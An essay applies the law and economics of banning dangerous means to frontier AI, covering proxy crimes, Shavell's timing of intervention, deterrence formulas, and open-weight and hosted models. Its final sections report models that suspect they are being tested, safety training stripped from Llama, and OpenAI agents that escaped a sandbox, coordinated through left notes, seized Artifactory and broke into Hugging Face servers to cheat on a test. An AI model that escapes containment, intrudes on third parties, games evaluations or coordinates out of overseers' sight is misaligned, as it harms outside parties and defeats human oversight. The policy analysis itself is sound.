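# Why the law bans dangerous means rather than harmful acts, and whether the reasons apply to frontier AI

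## What it means to ban a means instead of an act

Most criminal law forbids acts. Burglary, for example, is entering a building without permission, meaning to steal or commit some other crime inside. Many legal systems also make it an offence to possess burglars' tools, even if the person has not entered a building. New York's version, published by the New York State Senate as *Possession of burglar's tools*, covers any article "adapted, designed or commonly used" for forcible entry or theft, if the circumstances show that the holder intends to use it that way or knows that somebody else does. A man carrying a pry bar and a sketch of a jeweller's alarm system can therefore be guilty of the offence before he reaches the shop.

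The burglary law is a conduct rule. It forbids a harmful use of the pry bar but lets anyone own one. A means ban forbids making, holding or supplying the thing itself, whether or not it harms anyone. The prohibition of nerve agents is about as pure an example as there is. A state can enforce a means ban through a possession offence, which punishes whoever holds the thing. It can also enforce the ban without putting anyone on trial, for example by having customs officers seize a forbidden import or a regulator refuse a factory its licence.

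Burglars'-tools statutes fall between a conduct rule and a means ban, and where each one falls depends on what the prosecutor has to prove. In New York, the prosecutor must show signs of a criminal purpose. The Code of Virginia, which makes the offence a felony, also requires intent, but it treats possession by anyone except a licensed dealer as prima facie evidence of that intent, so the tools alone prove it unless the defendant has an answer. An English Act of 1851, which Bystranowski and Mungan's *Proxy Crimes* (2021) cites as a model for many American statutes, listed the tools and required little more than knowing possession. The less the prosecutor has to prove about intent, the closer a statute comes to banning the object itself. The choice of objects then matters a good deal, since these lists can include ordinary tools, as California's does with the screwdriver.

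### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

Banning possession of a thing is one way for the state to intervene early. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Steven Shavell classifies all law by when it intervenes, a scheme he first set out in his article *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993).

The earliest the law can intervene is before the act, which Shavell calls prevention. His examples include a town fencing its reservoir so that polluters cannot reach the drinking water, a regulator refusing a nuclear power plant permission to operate, and a police officer taking a gun out of someone's hand. Prevention does not depend on what the person thinks about penalties, because it takes the choice away.

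The law can also step in after the act, whether or not any harm has followed. Suppose a safety rule requires hotels to install sprinklers and one hotel opens without them. An inspector can fine the owner even though no fire has broken out. The owner could still run the hotel without sprinklers, but this act-based sanction gives them a financial reason not to. Punishing someone who shoots at another person and misses is also an act-based sanction.

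The last moment the law can intervene is after harm occurs. If something falls from a crane and injures a passer-by, the passer-by can sue the construction firm for damages in tort, the branch of law under which injured people claim compensation. No court is involved until the injury occurs. Such damages are a harm-based sanction, as is the extra punishment for murder over attempted murder.

Tort and contract law mostly apply after harm has occurred. Criminal law can intervene before a dangerous act, after the act but before any harm, or after harm. Safety regulation combines the first two. For example, an inspector may keep a restaurant closed until it passes inspection, and may later fine it for badly marked exits.

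Possession offences do not fit neatly into this scheme because Shavell's basic model has only one act, such as firing a gun. He briefly allows for a series of acts, and observes that preventing a shooting might then mean stepping in when the person brandishes the gun. Possession comes before brandishing. When someone is caught carrying burglars' tools, the prison term is an act-based sanction for the carrying, while the arrest and confiscation count as prevention of the burglary.

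A ban on means threatens people with punishment and also makes the tools harder to get or keep. Someone who fears prison may leave the tools at home. Someone who does not fear it is stopped only if the police find the tools in time or no shop will sell them. So if a ban is defended as a way to stop people who do not fear punishment, its value depends on how well it keeps the tools from them or takes them away in time.

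Shavell writes that if the state cannot tell who will draw a gun and who will merely carry one, it may do best to wait, leaving carrying alone and punishing only those who brandish their weapons in a menacing way. In the same chapter, he finds it rational to punish people for carrying certain concealed weapons, because the expected harm is large, but not for carrying a concealed pocket knife. These positions are compatible, because whether to punish carrying depends heavily on the particular object and on what officials know about the people who carry it.

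### From presumed offences to proxy crimes

The idea of punishing a harmless act because of its connection with a harmful one is old. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, described such crimes in his *Principles of the Penal Code* and called them presumed or evidentiary offences. *Bentham on Presumed Offences* (Schauer, 2011) dates the work to around 1789 and its publication in French to 1802. *Regulation by generalization*, by Schauer and Zeckhauser, explains one of Bentham's examples. English law made it an offence to hold shipwrecked property whose identifying marks had been painted over or scraped off. An honest buyer might remove the marks to get rid of traces of the last owner, but most people who did so were hiding a theft, so the law treated the missing marks as a sign of one. In another of Bentham's examples, a mother who concealed the birth of an illegitimate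 child committed a felony because lawmakers took the concealment to mean that she had killed the child or intended to.

Schauer describes Bentham as grudgingly accepting these laws as a remedy for weak procedure and weak courts. Bystranowski and Mungan report that he thought the evidence in such cases was good enough to convict the person of the main crime, theft or infanticide, and that he blamed the separate offences on a legislature that expected juries to be too lenient.

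Bentham also kept a separate heading for a similar-looking offence, the sale of gunpowder or poison by someone with no criminal purpose. Both kinds of offence punish conduct that may be innocent, but for different reasons. Scraped-off marks are evidence of a theft that has probably already happened. Poison on a shop shelf is not evidence of a crime, but it makes a future poisoning possible. Modern bans on dangerous things descend mainly from the second kind of offence, although lawyers often discuss them under the heading of evidence. Burglars' tools serve as evidence and also make a future crime possible, which is perhaps why writers on the subject return to them so often.

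Today the usual term is proxy crime. Bystranowski and Mungan define it as conduct that is not wrongful in itself and that society has no inherent reason to deter, but that the state criminalises to reduce the harm from some other activity. They contrast it with drunk driving. Some drunk drivers get home without putting anyone in danger, so the drink-driving law also catches people who did no harm. But drunk driving as a class injures people without any further wrongdoing, whereas carrying a pry bar does not. Speeding is like drunk driving in this respect, so by their definition neither is a proxy crime.

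Proxy crimes and means bans overlap, but they are not the same. Britain, Australia and Denmark have made it a crime to travel without a legitimate purpose to areas that terrorist groups control, which is a proxy crime that bans no object. A ban on keeping a nerve agent at home has a reason beyond what the owner might do with it, because the agent can leak from its container and kill the neighbours even if the owner is peaceable.

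Bystranowski and Mungan identify three uses for proxy crimes, the first of which is to make proof easier. To convict an official of bribery, a prosecutor has to prove that the money was given in exchange for a favour, and people generally make such bargains in private and leave no trace of them. To convict the official of accepting an illegal gratuity, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove the exchange, only that the official took the gift.

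Banning a means can also make the harmful act more expensive. The United States requires anyone who carries more than $10,000 in cash across the border to declare it. A drug trafficker who wants to launder money abroad must either risk the penalty for undeclared cash or find a more expensive route, and either way trafficking becomes less profitable. This works even if the police never catch a courier, but the effect is small if the other route is nearly as good.

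Finally, a possession offence lets police step in earlier. An officer who finds burglars' tools in a car during an unrelated search can make an arrest immediately. Without the offence, the officer would have to wait for a break-in or for something a court would recognise as an attempt. Laws against conduct that follows the main crime, such as moving its proceeds, seldom allow this, because the harm has already happened.

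A single offence can serve all of these purposes, and Bystranowski and Mungan think burglars'-tools laws do. But each purpose depends on a different fact about the object. Possession is evidence of crime only if innocent people rarely have the object. A ban hinders criminals only if the crime is hard to commit without the object, and it allows an early arrest only if the police find the object before it is used. A law can therefore serve one purpose without serving another. Florida treats possession of more than 28 grams of cocaine as a stand-in for dealing, since ordinary users seldom carry that much, but a dealer can respond by carrying less. Whether such a law is worth having depends partly on how its gains compare with its burdens on the innocent, which Bystranowski and Mungan weigh in a formal cost-benefit model. It also depends on whether it is just to punish harmless conduct at all,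 which the legal philosopher Michael Moore denies.

Arguments for banning a means tend to rest on four conditions. First, the harmful act goes unnoticed until it is too late to stop, or cannot be traced to the person who did it. Second, sanctions cannot deter the people likely to do it, because they have too little money to pay damages (lawyers call such people judgment-proof), do not fear prison, or live beyond the reach of any court. Third, the harm is irreversible, so compensation cannot restore what the victims lost. Fourth, the means has a chokepoint, a stage in its making or supply that few suppliers control and officials can monitor cheaply. Shavell's chapter covers detection, the reach of sanctions and the cost of control, but it does not treat irreversible harm separately, so the case for counting it has to come from elsewhere.

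### Frontier AI as a means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Each consists of an enormous list of numbers, called weights. To train a model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text and completes tasks well. Training is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and several laws use this number as a threshold. The finished weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and adequate hardware can run the model using a tiny fraction of the computation that training took.

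Most people use these models in hosted form, where the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company. Users send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. The company can record a request, refuse it, or close the user's account. With an open-weight model, such as the Llama models Meta has published, anyone may download the weights. Users can run the model on their own machines without being monitored, and they can remove the developer's built-in refusals by training it further.

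A dangerous capability is an ability that would let a model, or a person using one, cause severe harm. The standard examples are giving a novice workable help with a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer networks. The term covers anything a model can do, even if it normally refuses. A model trained to decline questions about pathogens may still hold the knowledge, which someone could reach by removing the refusals. In legal terms, the refusals resemble a conduct rule that the developer enforces on users, while the capability is a property of the model itself.

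That is why a frontier model can look like a candidate for a means ban, though it is an odd one. A general-purpose model has more innocent uses than a pry bar, which has plenty, or a nerve agent, which has next to none. Having one is almost no evidence of what its owner plans to do, so Bentham's reasoning about scraped-off marks would not support a ban. A ban would have to be justified on the grounds that it makes harmful acts harder to commit or allows earlier intervention. Some AI researchers also worry that a sufficiently capable model could do serious damage through its own actions, with no human wrongdoer involved. If they are right, running such a model is more like drunk driving than like carrying a pry bar, and the definition of a proxy crime no longer fits.

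Control could apply at three stages of a model's life. During training, the dangerous model does not exist yet, so an official who refuses permission for a training run acts on a forecast of what it will produce, much like the regulator in Shavell's example who refuses to let a nuclear plant operate. After training, a known developer holds the weights. A government can then require the developer to guard the weights and test for dangerous capabilities, limit who may use the hosted service, or order it shut down. Rules against harmful conduct also have a fair chance of working at this stage, because the company can see what its users ask for.

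The third stage begins when copies get out, because the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. The file may then be on any number of computers, with no list of their owners. A rule against the model itself would have to apply to every holder, which in practice means making possession an offence. The alternative is to punish only misuse. Many hosted models never reach this stage, but a theft can take one there overnight, without any decision by its developer. The timing of a rule, in Shavell's sense, also depends on which act it is measured from. A fine for publishing weights comes after publication but before anyone has misused a copy.

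## The economic test for stepping in before harm

Economists who study accident law usually judge a rule by its total cost to society. They add up the harm that still happens, the money people spend to avoid it, the value of the useful things people stop doing, and the expense of courts and inspectors. By this test, a rule that applies before harm occurs is better than one that applies afterward only if its total cost is lower.

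*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) uses the test to compare tort liability with safety regulation. Shavell argued that the choice depends on four factors: whether the state or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. In 1993 he extended the comparison to other methods of enforcement, and in his 2003 chapter he applied the same factors to prevention.

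### Which way each factor pushes

The case for early intervention is stronger when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. The threat of large damages does little to deter a firm with few assets, so Shavell suggests that a court order stopping its dangerous activity may work better. The case is also stronger when a lawsuit is unlikely. After a leak from a nuclear plant, for instance, a cancer patient may never find out whether the leak or something else caused the disease, so the plant's owner can expect to escape many of the claims.

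Waiting until harm occurs is usually cheaper to administer, because most dangerous behaviour never hurts anyone and a system that waits can ignore it. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates this with restaurant sprinklers. Suppose a sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of harm. The system saves $3,000 in expected harm, so it is worth installing. Inspecting every restaurant costs $500 each, including those that would never have a fire.

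Under the negligence rule, an injurer pays damages only if they failed to take proper care, and a court checks for sprinklers only after a fire. Restaurants install them anyway, because a restaurant without them runs a 4% risk of owing $100,000. With sprinklers, fires break out at 1% of restaurants, so the expected cost of checking is $5 per restaurant. Random inspections would bring the cost of checking under regulation closer to that figure, but it would still be higher. The result assumes that the owner can pay and that victims always sue, which is why Shavell still sees a place for regulation.

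Prevention can be cheaper than either system if a simple barrier is enough. A tollgate at the mouth of a tunnel keeps out trucks with hazardous cargo without anyone having to investigate the drivers. But to prevent bad driving in general, the state would have to put a police officer in every car.

The main argument for waiting until harm occurs is that the state then needs much less information. An exposed live wire is almost harmless in a locked attic but could kill a child beside a playground. An official who doesn't know how likely anyone is to step on the wire cannot work out the right fine. If a court waits until somebody is hurt, the injury is itself evidence that the wire was dangerous. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that liability never requires the state to estimate expected harm, because injurers pay for the harm that occurs. An owner who expects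 to pay has a reason to act on what they know about the wire.

The same ignorance weakens the case for banning a means. Officials may know that criminals use pry bars without knowing which owners are criminals. If the state cannot tell dangerous acts from safe ones, it often does better to wait and penalize only the acts that cause harm.

The state sometimes knows more about a danger than the people creating it. If officials have learned that an insecticide causes cancer and farmers have not, the threat of damages will change little, because the farmers see no danger to avoid. The state could ban the insecticide, but Shavell notes that it could instead tell the farmers, which would make early intervention unnecessary unless the information is costly or impossible to pass on.

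Waiting for harm means that someone has to be hurt before the law acts. That is tolerable for most accidents, because each one does limited harm and courts see many of them. It is much harder to accept if a single accident could kill thousands of people.

Ordinary accidents meet nearly all the conditions for waiting until harm is done. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. No regulator could know much about that tree and garage. The neighbour knows who did the damage and has a good reason to sue, and the man can probably pay, perhaps through insurance. In the 2003 chapter, Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases as they do now if they dealt with every dangerous act, including leaving a pavement icy or making a careless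 turn.

When legislators regulate before harm occurs, they tend to choose things that officials can judge and check. Fire codes require sprinklers and marked exits, but they normally don't regulate how much wood a hotel stores in its basement. Bans on objects are practical for a similar reason. A customs officer can usually find out whether a traveller is carrying a banned object far more easily than what the traveller means to do with it.

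### Counting the gains and losses of a ban

Bystranowski and Mungan put the trade-off into a formula for proxy crimes. They divide the population into potential offenders, who would use the banned conduct to further a harmful act, and law-abiding people, who would engage in it only for innocent reasons. In Bystranowski and Mungan's model, the gain from a ban is

γ × [H(0) − (1 − p) × H(s)]

and the loss is

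(1 − γ) × B(s) + C.

The symbols have these meanings:

- γ (gamma) is the share of potential offenders in the population.
- s is the severity of the penalty for the proxy crime.
- H(0) is the average harm that a potential offender does if there is no ban.
- H(s) is the average harm that a potential offender would do under a ban with penalty s if the police stopped nobody in time.
- p is the share of those remaining harmful acts that the police stop because the ban let them step in early.
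- B(s) is the benefit that the average law-abiding person loses by giving up the banned conduct.
- C is the cost of enforcement, including the burden on the people whom courts punish.

The gain has two parts. Deterrence contributes γ × [H(0) − H(s)], the harm that offenders no longer attempt. Prevention contributes γ × p × H(s), the harm that they attempt and the police stop.

In a made-up example, using any unit of money, one person in a hundred is a potential offender, so γ is 0.01. Each potential offender would do 1,000 of harm on average without a ban and 700 with one. Under the ban, the police stop a fifth of the remaining harm, so p is 0.2. Law-abiding people lose 2 each, and enforcement costs 0.5 per head of population. The gain per head is 0.01 × (1,000 − 0.8 × 700), or 4.4, of which deterrence accounts for 3 and prevention for 1.4. The loss per head is 0.99 × 2 + 0.5, or 2.48. The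 gain is larger, so the ban passes the test.

| Share of potential offenders (γ) | H(0) | H(s) | Gain | Loss | Does the ban pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 700 | 4.4 | 2.48 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 700 | 0.44 | about 2.5 | No |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 440 | about 2.5 | Yes |

In the second row, potential offenders are ten times rarer. The ban's gain falls to a tenth, while the loss barely changes because nearly everyone was already law-abiding. With these harms and costs, the ban breaks even at about one potential offender in 177 people.

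In the third row, offenders are still rare but the harm is a thousand times larger, and the ban easily passes the test. This result depends on the guess at H, and an advocate free to choose any H can justify a ban on almost anything. Police and insurance records give some idea of the harm burglars do, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. With γ at 0.001, the ban breaks even when H(0) is about 5,700, so two people who put the harm at 1,000 and at 10,000 would reach opposite conclusions.

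A large H does not justify a ban that has no effect, because H multiplies whatever the ban achieves. Someone planning a mass killing may not care about a penalty for possession. If no potential offender cares, H(s) equals H(0) and the ban deters no one. In the third row, the gain then drops from 440 to 200, and the remaining 200 comes entirely from prevention. If the police also find nothing in time, the gain is zero at any level of harm.

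The table holds C at 0.5 for simplicity. Bystranowski and Mungan break it down as

C = (σs + k) × [γ × c(s) + (1 − γ) × b(s)].

Here k is the fixed cost of punishing one person, such as the time proceedings take and the inconvenience of searches and seizures, and σ (sigma) is the cost of each unit of penalty. The share of potential offenders whom courts punish for the proxy crime is c(s), and the share of law-abiding people whom they punish for it is b(s). The model assumes that c(s) is larger than b(s), which holds as long as courts seldom punish the innocent.

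They conclude that a ban of this kind is less likely to pay when:

- it does little to help the police stop harmful acts in time (p is small);
- the fixed costs of enforcement are large (k is large);
- few people would engage in the conduct to further a crime (γ is small);
- each extra unit of punishment is expensive to impose (σ is large);
- law-abiding people quickly give up the conduct as penalties rise (B(s) climbs steeply);
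- offenders do almost as much harm as before when penalties rise (H(s) falls slowly).

Legislators cannot set these values independently. If they ban every tool that might help a burglar, the police can stop more burglaries, so p rises, but B(s) rises too because carpenters and locksmiths own the same tools. If they ban only tools that few people except burglars own, innocent people lose little, but burglars can carry tools that aren't banned.

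The rule on carrying undeclared cash across a border does better on some of these counts. Airports already have screening equipment and staff, so k is small, and a law-abiding traveller only has to fill in a form. Bystranowski and Mungan treat how many such travellers there are as an open empirical question.

They also find that even a very mild penalty is worthwhile, whether or not it deters anyone, if the ban lets the police prevent enough harm to cover the fixed costs of enforcement. This comes close to the reasoning behind seizing a dangerous object, where the main benefit is that the holder no longer has it.

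### Using liability and regulation together

Legislators can also use both systems at once, which economists have found is usually best. In Shavell's formal model, each party spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, P(x), falls as x rises. The harm an accident would cause, h, varies between parties. The socially best level of care minimises x + P(x) × h. A party facing only liability instead minimises x + P(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that a victim sues and y is what the party owns. It therefore spends too little on care if q is below 1 or the harm exceeds its assets.

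Each party knows the harm h it would cause, but a regulator knows only how h is distributed across the population, so it must set one standard for everybody. In Shavell's numerical example, harms are spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best uniform standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. That is too much for anyone who would cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for anyone who would cause more.

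Liability alone does better than this standard if parties own $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a suit, or own $70,000 and face a 65% chance. The standard alone does better if they own $60,000 and face a 50% chance.

In the first two cases, combining regulation with liability works better than either alone, and the best standard is lower than it would be under regulation alone. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a suit, the best standard falls to $70, and it binds only the parties who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. Everyone else already spends more than that for fear of a lawsuit, so the regulator can require less of the safest parties without the more dangerous ones taking less care. In the third case, with assets of $60,000, the threat of a lawsuit is so weak that liability adds nothing to the standard. If victims always sue and parties can always pay, liability alone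 is enough.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anybody is short of money or escapes a suit. In their model, firms are unsure how much care a court will later demand. They take too little care if the uncertainty is large and too much if it is small, because in that case a little extra spending greatly reduces the chance that a court will find them negligent.

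A minimum safety standard always makes these firms more careful, so it helps in the first situation and makes matters worse in the second. Where it helps, the best standard is usually lower than the level of care society wants, because the threat of a lawsuit makes firms take the remaining care. In 1987, the paper gave genetic engineering as an example of large uncertainty and car accidents as an example of small uncertainty. It also notes that the law often combines safety regulation with liability. American drug makers have to test a new medicine before the federal regulator will license it, and they remain liable to patients afterwards.

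In both models, the early rule sets a minimum level of care and the activity stays lawful, so they support a licence with conditions more directly than an outright ban.

### Who knows more about what an AI model can do

Two of the terms in Bystranowski and Mungan's formula are fairly clear for frontier AI. Because general-purpose models have many innocent uses, γ is small and a ban on holding or using one would make B large. The case for a ban would then rest mostly on H and on how much of it a ban would prevent. Both depend on what a model can do, and the regulator and the developer know different amounts about that.

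Before a training run, the developer can make the better forecast because it has the results of its earlier models. Its advantage grows once it has the finished weights, because it can test the model and study how people use it. If the public can use a hosted version, outsiders at least learn something from users, researchers and journalists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model used only inside a company produces no such signals. Regulators could not independently find out which of these models existed, what they could do or how companies were using them.

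*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) would address the same gap with reporting rules, under which developers disclose the capabilities and uses of their internal models and the safety measures and governance they apply. Developers could put the details in public documents or in confidential reports to regulators, such as those under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

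Shavell's reasoning suggests using liability rather than early regulation when a developer knows more than the state. Weil (2024) roughly agrees, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. He was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived.

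Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, has since made a stronger objection. Society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their models, and liability may discourage them from investigating those risks and disclosing what they find. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and he wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate.

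The disagreement depends partly on how the developer learns of the danger. The owner of the live wire already knows where it lies. A developer has to pay for tests, and a dangerous result may later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the risk. But a company that must pay for harm also has a reason to learn about it first. Which incentive is stronger depends on the liability rule. A developer may gain from not having looked under negligence, but strict liability makes an injurer pay whether or not it was careless, so ignorance is no defence and Ramakrishnan's worry about investigation has less force. His worry about disclosure remains, because a company that publishes a danger helps future plaintiffs under either rule.

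Governments may also know things that developers do not, such as secret details of weapons design or which groups are trying to obtain a weapon. An extension of Shavell's 1983 model covers cases where part of the harm depends on a party's own circumstances, which only the party knows, and part on a common factor that only the regulator knows. In his example, the common factor adds nothing, $10,000 or $20,000 to the harm, and the parties assume the average. If it adds $20,000, the best standard to use alongside liability rises from $70 to $81. If it adds nothing, the regulator should set no standard, because the parties already take more than enough care. So secret knowledge of a threat can justify an early rule even if the developer understands its own model far better than officials do.

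The regulator can also try to learn more before it chooses a rule. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a regulator that cannot see how risky developers believe their systems to be. In their model, taxes on the expected damage do not reach the best outcome, because developers with different beliefs respond to them differently, but a two-stage policy does. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to release or needs a restricted trial. After a trial, it uses the results to approve the system for release or withdraw it.

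That policy suits the period when the developer holds the weights, because the regulator can still order the developer to withdraw the model. But neither the regulator nor the developer can reliably tell in advance which users are dangerous. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore favours punishment after the fact as the main way to police illegal uses of AI, though it argues that developers should still have to reduce the major harms their systems could cause.

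Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses much of its advantage in knowledge. A university or a government laboratory can download the model, remove its refusals and test it without asking anyone, but by then it is too late to order the model withdrawn.

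## Acts that cannot be detected or traced in time

Someone deciding whether to commit a harmful act has to consider the chance of punishment as well as its size. Suppose an act does $1,000 of harm and the police catch one offender in four. A fine of $1,000 then costs offenders $250 on average, and anyone who gains more than that will go ahead. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the standard correction, which goes back to Bentham. The optimal fine is

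h / p

where h is the harm and p is the probability of detection. Here it is $1,000 / 0.25, or $4,000. The average cost to an offender is then $1,000 again, so people commit the act only if they gain more from it than others lose.

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that a state can save money by catching fewer people and fining them more. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance, and it needs fewer police. If this always worked, poor detection would never be a reason to ban a dangerous means, because a heavier penalty would make up for it.

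The formula stops working as p nears zero. For the same $1,000 of harm, the fine rises to $100,000 if the police catch one offender in a hundred and to $10 million if they catch one in ten thousand. Nobody can pay more than they own, so for a person with $50,000, the formula fails once p drops below 2%. At a p of 0.1%, that person faces an average fine of at most $50, and at a p of zero, no fine has any effect.

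A fine for carelessness can work at a somewhat lower chance of detection, because it only has to make the precaution cheaper than the expected fine. If a $700 precaution would prevent the harm and the chance of detection is 25%, any fine above $2,800 is enough. This does not help against people who intend the harm.

Prison adds to the threat when an offender can't pay a larger fine, but long sentences don't make up well for a low chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell's later survey, *Law, public enforcement of* (2008), explains that the first years in prison may be the worst and that criminals tend to give little weight to distant ones. Doubling the sentence may therefore not make up for halving the chance of detection.

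Punishing a dangerous act before it does harm can lower the fine to an amount the offender can pay. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an oil shipper, whose storage tanks may be easier to inspect than its leaks are to detect. Suppose a leak does $10 million of harm and investigators trace one leak in twenty. The formula gives a fine of $200 million, which could bankrupt the company. If a badly maintained tank has a 1% chance of leaking, the expected harm from using it is only $100,000. If inspectors check one ship in four, the fine is $400,000. In other cases the harm is easier to detect than the dangerous act, since the police may easily catch a driver who hits somebody but miss one who only speeds.

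### Unnoticed, untraceable and consensual acts

To punish an offender, the authorities have to learn of the act and then identify the offender. If victims notice half of all offences and the police solve a tenth of those, p is 5% and the fine has to be twenty times the harm. Laws against dangerous means can help with either step.

People usually don't find out that their phones are tapped, so they can't report it. Since 1968, US federal law has made it a crime to make, sell or possess a device whose design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. A hidden microphone is hard to find once installed, but the seller has to advertise it to customers, and the police can see those advertisements.

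A poisoning may be obvious while the poisoner remains unknown. Britain's Arsenic Act of 1851 therefore required sellers to record the names of buyers. Sellers also generally had to colour the white powder with soot or indigo, which made it harder to hide in food. Pollution can be even harder to trace. No court could have worked out which cars put the lead in a particular child's blood, so damages could not have deterred the drivers. Governments banned leaded petrol instead.

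Investigators may also identify the wrong person, which weakens deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell write εA for the chance that a court acquits a guilty suspect and εC for the chance that it convicts an innocent one. With a fine of f and a chance p of being brought to court, an offence is profitable if the gain exceeds (1 − εA − εC) × p × f. If the fine is $4,000, p is 25%, and courts acquit a fifth of guilty suspects and convict a tenth of innocent ones, the gain needed to make the offence profitable falls from $1,000 to $700. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence because people who risk punishment anyway have less to lose by breaking the law.

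Drug dealing poses a different problem, because the buyer and the seller both know what happened and neither wants to tell the police. Private lawsuits don't help either, because there is no victim who wants to sue. But somebody still has the drugs after the sale, and a laboratory can identify them. Possession offences let the police make a case from the drugs alone, though they have to search people to find them.

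Even when the police trace an offender, they may do so too late to prevent the harm. Solving a poisoning ten years later may discourage other poisoners, but it does not save the victim.

### When holding a thing is easier to detect than misusing it

The argument for banning a dangerous thing because its misuse is hard to detect depends on possession being easier to detect than misuse. People who make the argument often leave this premise out, but people who plan a crime have good reason to hide their tools as well.

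Airport security can find a gun before it is used. Every passenger goes through the same checkpoint and accepts a search as a condition of flying, and a gun shows up on a scanner. A shooting on board would be noticed at once, but too late to prevent it. The same scanner also finds knives and bombs, so the cost of looking for each is small. Polinsky and Shavell call this general enforcement, giving the example of a police officer at the roadside who can spot litterers as well as speeding drivers.

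With knives kept at home, by contrast, misuse is much easier to detect than possession. Nearly every kitchen has a knife, so the police would have to search millions of homes to find them. A stabbing leaves a wound, and there is often a suspect who knew the victim. English law lets people keep knives in the kitchen but punishes them for carrying most knives in public without a good reason.

A file on a laptop is even harder to find. It has no smell or shape, it can be stored on an encrypted disk, and copying it leaves the original in place, so nobody notices anything missing. Companies that store customers' files can check them against a list of forbidden ones, but this catches only people who upload the file. Otherwise the police need a reason to suspect the owner before they search the machine, and that reason will often be evidence of misuse. If the misuse harms somebody who complains,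 a conduct rule probably helps the police more than a ban on the file.

A ban on possession may add some deterrence even when possession is harder to detect than misuse, because the state can punish both. Suppose the police solve 2% of misuse cases and independently find 1% of holders before any misuse. An offender's chance of punishment rises from 2% to about 3%, so the fine needed to deter misuse falls from fifty times the harm to about thirty-four times. If the police could find 30% of holders, a fine of just over three times the harm would be enough. A ban adds little if the police find almost nobody who breaks it, and it still burdens everyone who obeys it.

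### Training runs and hosted models

A large AI training run is easier to detect than misuse of the finished model. The companies that supply the run's chips, building and electricity all know that something large is going on, whereas misuse might take one person an afternoon. An official who wants to act early can therefore look for training runs, although finding one does not reveal what the model will be able to do. Tests of the finished model may not settle how it will behave either. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models often suspect they are in a test, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

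Small training runs are much harder to detect. George Balston describes one in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 analysis from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. Researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 in about five minutes, on a single chip, for less than a dollar. The larger version took well under an hour. No supplier would notice a job of that size, so watching large runs does little to stop people from modifying a model that is already public.

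The provider of a hosted model can keep a record of what users ask, which makes misuse easier to detect. In July 2026, OpenAI reported disrupting a network based in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment scams, romance scams and impersonating the police. Easier detection weakens the case for banning a model on the grounds that its misuse is hard to detect. Records are less useful for identifying people, because they lead to an account, and a criminal can use a false name or somebody else's login.

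Provider records also do not help if nobody at the provider is watching. The clearest example so far involved a model that OpenAI itself was testing.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of what followed, was an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The test, ExploitGym, involves finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which carry out long tasks by issuing commands on a computer, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, but they could fetch software through Artifactory, JFrog's package-storage program, which OpenAI ran on its own machines.

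The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, using publicly exposed logins and flaws in its software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently related to this kind of test.

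OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, agents stuck on impossible tasks began to leave notes for each other in Artifactory. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of this activity and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they decided that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It took Artifactory offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response had not understood how much the agents were communicating.

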